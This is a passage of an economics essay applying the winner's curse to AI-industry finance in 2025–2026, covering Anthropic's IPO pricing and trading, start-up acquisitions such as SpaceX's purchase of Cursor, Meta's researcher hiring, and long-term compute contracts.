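In August six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected it to list at $2 trillion or more, according to Augment's *Anthropic Reportedly Targets SpaceX's IPO Record*, and the same figure was still circulating in October. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the annual return to a buyer at $2 trillion over ten years if revenue grew as fast as Alphabet's had in its best decade. If the following year's revenue was about $82 billion, the return would be 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the 5% available on US government bonds. If it was $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%. Both revenue forecasts could be defended from the same filing, so buyers' estimates should vary widely, and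 the most optimistic buyer runs the greatest risk of overpaying.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites reports that prospective buyers then discussed lower valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. On 10 November Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was evidently strong, since eight days later it sold 980 million at $83.

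News reports gave very different totals for the money raised and the company's value. Most of them were correct, but they counted different shares.

| Reported figure | Shares counted | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $64bn raised | 825m, the original plan | $78 |
| $81bn raised | 980m sold to the public at first | $83 |
| $93.5bn raised | 1,127m, after the banks used their option to buy 147m more | $83 |
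| $119.5bn raised | 1,440m, including a private sale to seven technology companies | $83 |
| About $1.1tn market value | About 13.4bn shares issued | $83 |
| About $1.5tn market value | About 18.3bn, including options, stock promised to staff and other claims | $83 |

The amounts raised follow from the final share counts Anthropic (2026) published. The two market values use the share counts in the November filing, plus the roughly 300 million extra shares the company sold. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) showed that the filing was consistent with every valuation in that day's headlines, from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. The smaller share count is too low, because most of the options will become shares if the price stays near its present level. The larger count is somewhat too high, because staff have to pay to use their options and some will leave before their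 stock is due.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17, which gave the public buyers a one-day gain of $16 billion, mostly at the expense of Anthropic's existing shareholders. Five days after the debut the shares fell below $83 for the first time, and their low that week was $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By 3 December they had reached a record of $123.18, with a close of $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

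Rock's argument fits part of this case. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic planned to sell 20% of the shares to individual investors. A raised price and a larger offering suggest that professionals wanted the shares, so by Rock's reasoning small investors had less to fear than in an offering that professionals avoided. But his model describes averages over many offerings, so one success can't confirm it.

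People who bought at the opening, by contrast, could get as many shares as they wanted at $111.50, because many of those who had paid $83 were happy to sell. Opening buyers were down 13% by the end of the day and 34% at the low, but up 7% by early December.

Some buyers gave little weight to the price. The seven technology companies, all suppliers or business partners, had agreed to invest $26 billion at whatever price the public paid. Index funds, which automatically buy the shares in an index, had to buy Anthropic's shares when the index company MSCI added them at the close on 30 November. By one estimate, such funds could take up to 30% of the shares on offer. Their purchases can push up a price even if no one has concluded that the shares are worth it.

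### A falling market or overpaying winners

*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes a fund manager who said that the offering "probably came in overpriced". The whole market was falling too. The usual way to estimate how much of the fall was specific to Anthropic is to subtract the change in a market index, scaled by how strongly the company's shares normally respond to it.

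EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index rose 2.31% on 27 November. If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market's rise accounts for 4.6 percentage points of their 10.98% gain, and the other 6.4 were particular to Anthropic. On 30 November the shares rose 15.86% and the index 1.45%, which leaves 13 points that the market doesn't account for, some of which may have come from the index funds. The factor of two is an assumption, because two weeks of trading is too little data to estimate it.

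The same calculation suggests that the market cannot explain all of the earlier fall. The shares lost 24% from the first day's close to the low, so if they moved twice as much as the index, the index would have had to lose 12% within a few days. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American indexes had already reached seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. Much of the market's decline therefore came before the listing. Anthropic's shares also missed a rally in AI shares on 23 November.

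Even so, a fall particular to Anthropic would not show that its buyers had suffered a winner's curse. The shares rose 62% from their low to early December, though the company published no new quarterly results in that time. A price that moves this much in ten days is a very rough measure of a company's worth. A direct test for the curse would use the banks' list of orders, including those from investors who dropped out below $83, and their reasons for dropping out.

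Subtracting the market's return also hides any error that all investors share, like the one about oil prices in 1980–82. If investors' shared forecast for AI proves too optimistic, the big AI companies in the index will fall along with Anthropic, and the adjusted results won't show the mistake.

### SpaceX as a comparison

An early fall below the offer price is a weak sign that buyers overpaid. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's offering, and its shares took about a month to fall below the offer price. Anthropic's shares took five days. Facebook's took two days in 2012, but anyone who kept them eventually made many times their money.

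SpaceX's price is an even weaker guide to whether anyone overpaid for AI. In the February merger, xAI made up only $250 billion of a combined $1.25 trillion. If SpaceX then lost 10% of its value, investors could have halved their estimate of xAI's value, or they could have lowered only their estimate of the rocket business. Since the merger, xAI's early backers have also owned shares in a company whose value depends mostly on businesses other than AI.

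### Whether the optimists were right

The best evidence against a winner's curse in the early rounds is that nearly everyone else underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

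An underestimate shared by all the bidders offsets the winner's overestimate. In the earlier example with five bidders, the highest estimate was $2 billion too high on average. If all five had also relied on a forecast that was $3 billion too low, the winner's estimate would have been $1 billion below the company's value on average, and the winner could have bid the full estimate and still expected to make money.

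But a general underestimate does not always protect the winner. The students who bid on the jar of coins also guessed too low on average, and the average winner still lost money. Optimistic buyers come out ahead if the general underestimate is larger than their own excess optimism, as it clearly was for Anthropic's early investors.

The old underestimate is weaker evidence about buyers in late 2026. Investors have seen the same results as Todd and raised their forecasts, so share prices may no longer reflect it. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was also roughly true for two years, and it did most of its damage after it stopped being true. Investors also rely on the plans of the company leaders Todd discusses, who were a little too optimistic.

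Looking only at Anthropic exaggerates how well investors did, because it is one of the great successes. Rolfes's comparison also includes Safe Superintelligence, a research company valued at $32 billion with no revenue. Still, prices in the early rounds were low enough for one success to cover the losses on many failures. Someone who had invested equal sums in Anthropic and 99 other AI companies in May 2023, and had lost everything on the other 99, would still have been slightly ahead in December 2026. An investor buying Anthropic at $2.2 trillion cannot count on a similar gain, because a hundredfold rise would value the company at $220 trillion, nearly twice the world's annual output.

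## Judging start-up acquisitions and pay offers to AI researchers

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares had a long public filing and a market price to work from. A company that buys a start-up or hires a researcher usually has neither. The start-up or researcher also knows much more than the company does about what is being sold, so the company can overpay even when nobody else is bidding.

### Buying from someone who knows more

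In the earlier exercise about a company with an informed owner, which William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985, an accepted offer of $60 a share lost $15 on average. A little algebra shows why every other offer loses too. Let the company be worth V to its owner, anywhere from $0 to $100, and 1.5V to the buyer. If the owner accepts an offer of b, V must lie between 0 and b, so it averages b/2, and the company is worth an average of

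1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b

to a buyer who has just paid b. The buyer loses a quarter of the price on average whenever the owner says yes. Smaller offers lose less, but the only way to avoid a loss is to offer nothing, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. Offers would make money only if the buyer could more than double the company's value.

Few people see this. Thaler reports that over 90% of subjects made a positive offer, even with real money at stake. In a follow-up, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds with feedback after each one. Five of them learned to bid a dollar or less, while the average bid of the others drifted up towards the end. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), Gary Charness and Dan Levin turned the exercise into a choice with no opponent. People still overbid, so misjudging another person's strategy can't explain the mistake. People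 seem to have trouble reasoning about what they would know after an event that hasn't happened yet.

Real buyers do better if they can establish a minimum value. If V can't be below $20, an accepted offer of b means that V averages (20 + b)/2, and the buyer makes money on average at any price between $20 and $60. In general, the buyer can offer up to three times the minimum without losing money on average. Signed contracts and engineers who have agreed to stay help establish a minimum for an AI start-up, but an impressive demonstration doesn't, because the founders chose which one to show.

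The founders may also know that customers are about to cancel, or that the product works well only with another company's model. But some founders sell because they can't afford enough computing, and a buyer can infer little from that about the quality of what they have built.

### What buyers paid and what they got

The table compares four well-known deals from 2025 with SpaceX's purchase of the coding start-up Cursor, which Simply Wall St's *SpaceX (SPCX) Takes Over A $60 Billion Coding Startup* (2026) ranks as the second-largest acquisition of a venture-backed company on record. Several prices come from press reports, and some deals may have had rival bidders who were never publicly known.

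| Deal | Price | Last private valuation | Known rival bidders | What the buyer got | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and io, May 2025 | About $6.5bn in shares | None published | None | The whole company, of which OpenAI already owned 23% | First device not due before March 2027 |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3bn | $13.8bn | None | A 49% non-voting stake; the chief executive and some staff | Scale's chief executive now leads Meta's AI lab |
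| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4bn | $1.25bn | One | A licence; the chief executive and some researchers | Google launched a coding tool, Antigravity |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20bn | $6.9bn | None | A licence; the founder and other senior staff | Nvidia announced a chip based on Groq's design |
| SpaceX and Cursor, August 2026 | $60bn in shares | $29.3bn | None | The whole company | First joint model released in August 2026 |

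Only the purchases of io and Cursor were full acquisitions. Google and Nvidia made licence-and-hire deals, which left behind each start-up's customers, contracts and remaining staff. These deals usually close much faster than a merger. But the licences were non-exclusive, so a rival could license the same technology, and the hired staff could leave. In August 2026 Google proposed another such deal, with Mechanize, worth $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

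Windsurf, which made a coding tool, is the only one of the five with a publicly known rival bid. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed, reportedly because of a dispute over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Google then paid $2.4 billion for the people and the licence, and within days another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, reportedly for about $250 million. Together, the two buyers paid less than OpenAI had offered. The agreement seems to have lapsed for reasons that had little to do with Windsurf's value, so Google had no strong reason to lower its estimate of that value.

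Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. The price valued the whole company at about $29 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Some of Scale's largest customers were Meta's competitors, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal, which Meta could have foreseen. If the stake was worth $7 billion without those customers, Meta paid the other $7.3 billion for Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, and the colleagues who came with him.

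Nvidia paid almost three times what Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models, had been worth three months earlier. There was no known rival bidder, so Nvidia's main risk was that Groq's owners knew more about the company than it did. Nvidia also had a strong reason of its own to pay, because it sells most of the chips that Groq's design might have replaced.

A case closer to the textbook winner's curse arose in October 2026. Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, a start-up that makes AI models run faster, for about $7 billion, after Anthropic had explored a $6 billion deal and decided against it, according to press reports summarized in *Big Tech AI Acquisitions Surge With Google's $32B Wiz Deal* (Blake, 2026). Anthropic had presumably studied Decart closely and would have used it for much the same purpose as Amazon. Amazon should want to know whether Anthropic decided against the deal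 because of something it found or because it needed the money elsewhere.

### How SpaceX bought Cursor

In April 2026, before committing to the full price, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or else pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Since declining to buy would have cost $10 billion, SpaceX had reason to complete the purchase if owning Cursor turned out to be worth more than the additional $50 billion.

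An option like this can turn a bad purchase into a good one. If Cursor is equally likely to be worth $30 billion or $80 billion to SpaceX, buying it outright for $60 billion loses $5 billion on average. If SpaceX can learn the true value before deciding, it gains $20 billion half the time and pays the $10 billion fee the other half, for an average gain of $5 billion. The benefit depends on SpaceX learning enough about Cursor's value during the months of working together, and it signed a binding agreement after only eight weeks.

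PitchBook (2026) put the price at 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion and noted that the announcement gave no indication of whether other bids could emerge. The Free Press Journal reported that Cursor had been discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation. If so, SpaceX bought control of Cursor for only 20% more than the valuation investors were considering for stakes without control.

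The sellers had reasons for concern that did not appear in the revenue figures. 鲍 (Bao), in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, describes Cursor's persistently negative gross margins, difficulty raising money and dangerous dependence on Anthropic. Cursor's payments to use Anthropic's models had once made up an estimated 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's managers had privately described their own coding tool, Claude Code, as mainly a research project, but by February 2026 it was bringing in about $500 million a year more than Cursor. SpaceX could have learned most of this before it signed, so these problems are not evidence that the sellers deceived it.

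SpaceX also had uses for Cursor that a fund would not have. Its AI division had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, as The Decoder reports, and it had many chips that Cursor needed. Morningstar's *SpaceX* judged the deal roughly neutral for SpaceX's shareholders, lowering its estimate of a fair share price from $63 to $62.

That estimate was far below the market price, which makes the $60 billion hard to interpret. The agreement valued the payment at SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing. At $135 a share, the price in SpaceX's public offering, Cursor's owners would have received 444 million shares. If each share was really worth the estimated $62, SpaceX paid about $28 billion. As with AOL and Time Warner, a buyer can pay a very high price in overvalued shares without hurting its own shareholders.

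It is too early to judge the result. Grok 4.6 was released two days before the deal closed, and Cursor (2026) called it an early look at what the companies could build together. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue then nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, but that includes revenue from computing leased to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX owned Cursor for only seven weeks of the quarter, so at $2.7 billion in revenue a year, Cursor would have added about $350 million of the $5 billion increase.

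### When the current employer does not match

A company that tries to hire a rival's researcher faces much the same problem as the buyer of a start-up. The economist Edward Lazear analysed it in *Raids and Offer Matching* (1986). In his model, the current employer knows the worker better than outsiders do, and can either match an outside offer or let the worker leave.

The earlier arithmetic also applies here. Suppose a researcher is worth 50% more to a rival than to her employer, and the rival offers $60 million. Her employer will match the offer if she is worth more than $60 million to it, so the rival hires her only if she is worth less. If her value to her employer is equally likely to be anything up to $100 million, the rival loses an average of $15 million on each successful hire.

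Hiring a researcher away from her employer can still make sense when she would be much more useful in the new job, or when the bidder knows something the employer doesn't. An employer may also decline to match an offer for reasons unrelated to the researcher's ability. If paying her $60 million would force it to give 20 colleagues an extra $5 million each, keeping her would cost $160 million, so it might let her go even if she were worth $150 million. Some employers don't have the money, and some researchers want to leave whatever the counter-offer.

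In 2025, Meta reportedly offered the head of Apple's AI models team more than $200 million over several years, and Apple did not try to match the offer. It is hard to tell whether Apple thought he was worth less or was unwilling to go so far above what it paid almost anyone else.

### Evidence from sport and Wall Street

Economists made an early test of the winner's curse using baseball's free agents, players whose contracts have ended and who can join any team. In a 1980 study cited by Thaler, James Cassing and Richard Douglas concluded that teams overpaid free agents. Kenneth Lehn (1984) found that free agents who changed teams later spent more time injured than those who re-signed with their old teams. This fits Lazear's argument, since the old team would know most about a player's health.

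The owners responded by refusing to compete for players. After the 1986 season no other team bid for Jack Morris, perhaps the best pitcher in his league that decade. Arbitrators later ruled that the owners had colluded, and the owners paid the players $280 million. The fall in pay therefore doesn't show that teams had learned to value players correctly.

American football offers better evidence because a salary cap limits what each team can spend, so overpaying a star leaves less for other players. Teams take turns choosing young players in an annual draft and often trade their turns. In *The Loser's Curse*, Massey and Thaler (2013) used 407 such trades to work out what teams thought each turn was worth. They compared this with the surplus players provided, meaning the cost of buying equivalent performance from an experienced player minus the young player's pay.

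The surplus rose through most of the first round, and the last player chosen in that round provided a larger average surplus than the first, although teams treated the first pick as worth three times the sixteenth. Over their first five years, first-round players started no games in 15.3% of seasons and were selected for the Pro Bowl, the all-star game, in 12.8%. Teams that traded early picks for several later ones won more games.

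Massey and Thaler attribute the error partly to the winner's curse, but also to overconfidence and a failure to allow for how poorly a college record predicts a professional career. Critics have objected that a team might sensibly pay extra for a small chance of a player who could transform it, and AI companies say much the same about researchers. Massey and Thaler found that teams did not lose any Pro Bowl players by trading down. This partly answers the objection, but a Pro Bowl place is a loose measure of a transformative player.

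AI companies also find it much harder than football teams to learn from past decisions. A team can watch the players it passed over perform every week, but an AI company can rarely tell what a particular researcher contributed to a rival's model.

The best evidence on skilled office work comes from Wall Street. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star analysts, who research companies and recommend which shares to buy. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest among those who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms performed worse for about two years, while those who moved to a stronger firm or brought colleagues showed no significant decline.

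If stars had declined only because firms hired them at their peak, those who brought their teams should have declined too. The pattern suggests that much of a star's performance depends on colleagues and the firm. Investors seem to have known this, because a firm's shares fell most when it hired a star from a stronger competitor.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta began its hiring drive after Llama 4, its flagship AI model, disappointed users in spring 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had been offered that much and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta, said he and two colleagues had not received $100 million. Both sides had a reason to slant their accounts,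 since Altman wanted loyal staff to look principled and Meta did not want every recruit to demand as much.

The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Press reports put its value at up to $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called them "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down in the summer of 2025 but joined Meta that October. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he was leaving by September 2026, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its new Muse models.

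Avi Verma and Ethan Knight left much sooner, returning to OpenAI after a few weeks, according to The Decoder (2025). *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a separate arrangement with the start-up "didn't work out as planned". But Meta also kept hiring. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined in August 2026, after going from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI earlier that year.

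Altman claimed that Meta "had to go quite far down their list", as Lazear's model would predict if OpenAI was fighting hardest for its best people. OpenAI did give many of its researchers large bonuses that summer. The Next Web (2026) counters that five members of one start-up's founding team left for Meta. This only partly rebuts his claim, because a start-up may be unable to match Meta's money even for someone it badly wants to keep. OpenAI's failure to keep a researcher is more informative about that researcher's value, since OpenAI could afford to pay.

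Groysberg and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for Meta. It often hired in groups, including four OpenAI researchers in one day (Fortune, 2025) and later three leaders of OpenAI's data-centre programme. It also had plenty of computing capacity. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new team's models. If Meta spends $100 billion, a researcher paid $200 million has to improve the results by only 0.2% to be worth the money. But nobody could measure an improvement that small, so the same argument could justify almost any offer.

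Another defence is that hiring a researcher hurts the rival that loses them. This has some value in a race, but only until the rival replaces the person or hires them back, as OpenAI soon did with Verma and Knight. If two companies each pay an extra $100 million to take an equally good researcher from the other, they have both spent the money without gaining an advantage.

Meta did recover after the hiring. It launched the Muse models and assistant in 2026, followed by a more capable model, Muse Wonder, although the strongest public models in December still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is a better result than the departures alone would suggest. We still can't tell whether Meta overpaid, because the new models also benefited from enormous spending on computing, and a smaller team at ordinary pay might have done nearly as well. Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would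 be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

### Paying as results come in

Buyers can reduce both the informed-seller problem and the cost of a mistake by making payment depend on later results. In Samuelson and Bazerman's exercise, where the company is worth V to its owner and 1.5V to the buyer, the buyer could offer 70% of the company's value after the sale. The owner would get 1.05V, slightly more than the company is worth to him, so he would accept however good or bad it is. The buyer would keep the other 0.45V, an average of $22.50 a share, whereas no fixed price earns a profit on average.

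A milestone payment is a cruder version, in which the sellers get part of the price only if, say, the product reaches a sales target. Founders who know they will miss the target should prefer cash upfront, so a refusal to accept any milestones is a warning sign. It isn't proof, because the founders may fear that the buyer will give their product too little computing capacity after the sale. Targets can also reward the wrong thing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" some of its results, and a bonus for high test scores would have made that more tempting. Once a buyer has merged a start-up's technology into its own products, it may not be able to measure the start-up's results separately.

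Vesting ties pay to how long an employee stays. Someone who is granted $200 million in equal parts over four years and leaves after one receives only $50 million. If the employee is equally likely to leave then or stay all four years, the company's expected payment is $125 million. Much of the reported pay at Meta was in shares that depended on staying, so the headline figures probably overstate what Meta will spend. In an acquisition, the buyer can put part of the price into a retention pool for engineers who stay for a fixed period, which protects the buyer if the team breaks up.

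Vesting limits what a company loses on employees who leave. It doesn't protect the company from an employee who stays and turns out to be ordinary, unless the company notices and dismisses them before the remaining shares vest. Candidates also ask for more total pay because they might never receive some of it.

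## Judging long-term compute contracts

A developer that orders too much computing capacity may have to pay for it for a decade, while a company that hires the wrong researcher can usually stop paying within a few years. The developer also has to order before it knows how many customers it will have, because a data centre takes a year or two to build.

### What a compute contract contains

Buyers and suppliers measure large amounts of computing in gigawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. In a statement on GIC's website, Anthropic listed up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

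Compute contracts can run for many years and start well after they are signed. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until April 2036. Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a six-year deal with the data-centre company Nscale for a site that would not open until late 2027.

Payment terms determine who loses money if demand falls short. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. If it uses only $100 billion of computing, it still owes the other $21.3 billion. It can leave its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

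The company that uses the chips often doesn't own them. Cape Fear Advisors describes a special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the special-purpose company's roughly $35 billion of debt, so most of the lenders depend more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's. Broadcom has also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest is added to the debt and compounds. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

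### Why capacity goes to the most optimistic buyer

Chips and electricity are limited in any year, so suppliers favour the developers that will pay the most and commit for the longest. These developers tend to have the highest forecasts of demand.

Suppose five developers want the same gigawatt, which will earn $15 billion a year, and their estimates of that figure are off by up to $6 billion. By the earlier formula, the highest estimate averages $19 billion. A developer that estimates $19 billion and signs for five years at $17 billion a year expects to make $10 billion in total but loses $10 billion.

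Part of the gigawatt's value is private, so a rival's low bid is not always a warning. A low bid is good news for the winner if the rival expects to lose customers to it, as in Echenique and Ho's model, but bad news if the rival expects businesses to spend less on AI.

### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei explained the buyer's problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing a year to start then. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

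The contracts would last about five years, so a shortfall of $200 billion a year would add up to $1 trillion. It would take a smaller error in forecasting growth than one might expect to ruin the buyer. Revenue would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and only $100 billion if the tenfold growth started a year late.

Anthropic's results since then support his caution, even though they were excellent. Steady growth of tenfold a year would have brought annualized revenue to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, and the actual figure was $68 billion. But Anthropic's growth had slowed to 47% a quarter, below the 78% needed to grow tenfold in a year. Even if it kept growing at 47% a quarter, its annualized revenue would be only about $565 billion at the end of 2027.

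Ordering too little computing is also risky. Amodei gave a simplified example of a developer that spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so its profit is $50 billion. If customers need only $25 billion of computing, revenue falls to $75 billion and the developer loses $25 billion, though it has plenty of spare capacity for research. If they need $75 billion, profit rises to $125 billion, but the developer has only $25 billion of computing left for training and may fall behind its rivals.

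Amodei said he had the impression that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet". This is weak evidence because he competes with those companies. But a developer that skipped the calculation would be especially prone to the winner's curse.

### How much to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order papers before knowing how many people will buy one. Suppose each dollar of computing brings in $1.50 if customers want it, as in Amodei's example. The amount customers will want is equally likely to cost anything from $100 billion to $400 billion a year. Ordering a dollar too little loses 50 cents of profit. Ordering a dollar too much loses $1, minus r, the amount the developer can get by renting out the unused capacity. The developer should keep adding to its order until

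chance that demand is below the order = 0.50/(0.50 + 1 − r)

At that point, the expected gain from spending another dollar on computing equals the expected loss.

| Resale value of $1 of unused computing | Best order per year | Average profit per year | Result if demand is only $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200bn | $75bn | −$50bn |
| 50 cents | $250bn | $88bn | −$25bn |
| 80 cents | $314bn | $104bn | +$7bn |

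A good resale market therefore justifies a much larger order. But resale prices would be lowest when the developer most needed to sell, because weak demand for AI would leave its rivals with spare capacity too. If a developer ordered $314 billion of capacity expecting to resell what it didn't need at 80 cents on the dollar, and got only 20 cents, it would lose $121 billion in the worst case. With no resale market, it would have ordered less and its worst-case loss would have been smaller.

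Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In this example, that would mean ordering $130 billion of computing. Average profit would fall to $63 billion, but the developer would make money even at the lowest demand. If unused computing can't be resold, this order is best only for a company that counts each dollar of it as a $4.50 loss, which is reasonable if a shortfall could destroy the company.

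None of this corrects for the winner's curse. A developer that expects to win capacity only when its forecast is higher than its rivals' should lower its whole range of forecast demand before choosing its order. If it lowers the range by $50 billion, every order in the table falls by $50 billion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals include optional amounts. The table's Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's filings and from press reports on earlier drafts, including KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. OpenAI has no public filing, so its figures come from its suppliers and company announcements. The figure for Amazon is AIStockWire's Amazon total minus Anthropic's minimum.

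| Buyer and supplier | Amount | Term | Buyer's right to leave | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's breach | Up from $111.1bn in September draft |
| Anthropic: Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's breach | Same as in September draft |
| Anthropic: Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach or undelivered capacity | Up from $31.4bn in September draft |
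| Anthropic: SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice after an initial period | Up from nearly $45bn in May |
| Anthropic: Broadcom-related chip leases | About $161.2bn | Not disclosed | Only for default | Figure from September draft |
| Anthropic: Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn | Not disclosed | Partly depends on suppliers' financing and sites | Figure from October draft |
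| OpenAI: Oracle | About $300bn | Five years | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | $250bn | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
| OpenAI: Amazon | About $138bn | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up from $38bn in November 2025 |
| OpenAI: CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4bn | Not disclosed | Can cancel part | CoreWeave's part up from $11.9bn in March 2025 to about $22.4bn later that year |

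OpenAI has lowered its overall spending plans, though not necessarily any signed contract. In late 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's filing of 2 November put its total computing and infrastructure commitments at about $895.4 billion, and its next filing, eight days later, put them at $900.9 billion. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn that much.

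The timing of the payments makes this less alarming. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. At that share, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover $117 billion of computing. That is three times its current rate, but well below the revenue needed to justify its share price. However, Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then.

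Even before the public offering, it also had enough cash and unused credit to cover two years of payments at the coming year's level, including the $14.8 billion of credit that Sean counts.

The weak point is that Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

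Some of the $895.4 billion may never fall due. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that $213.8 billion of it is in commitments that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda fails to secure its site. Such conditions protect Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't get, but they could also leave it short of computing it was counting on if lenders lose confidence in small suppliers.

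### The supplier's version of the curse

Suppliers can suffer a winner's curse too, because the contract tends to go to the lowest bidder. Suppose five suppliers compete for a contract that will cost $240 billion to fulfil, and the errors in their cost estimates are independent and spread evenly between $30 billion too low and $30 billion too high. The lowest estimate will be $20 billion too low on average, or $220 billion. If the supplier with that estimate adds $15 billion for profit, it bids $235 billion and loses $5 billion.

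A supplier can also win a contract because it overestimates the chance that the customer will pay. Say a contract is worth $300 billion if the customer pays in full, but the supplier recovers only $120 billion if the customer can't. If the supplier's costs are $240 billion, it breaks even when the chance of full payment is two-thirds. A supplier that puts the chance at 90% expects to make $42 billion, while one that puts it at 60% expects to lose $12 billion and stays out.

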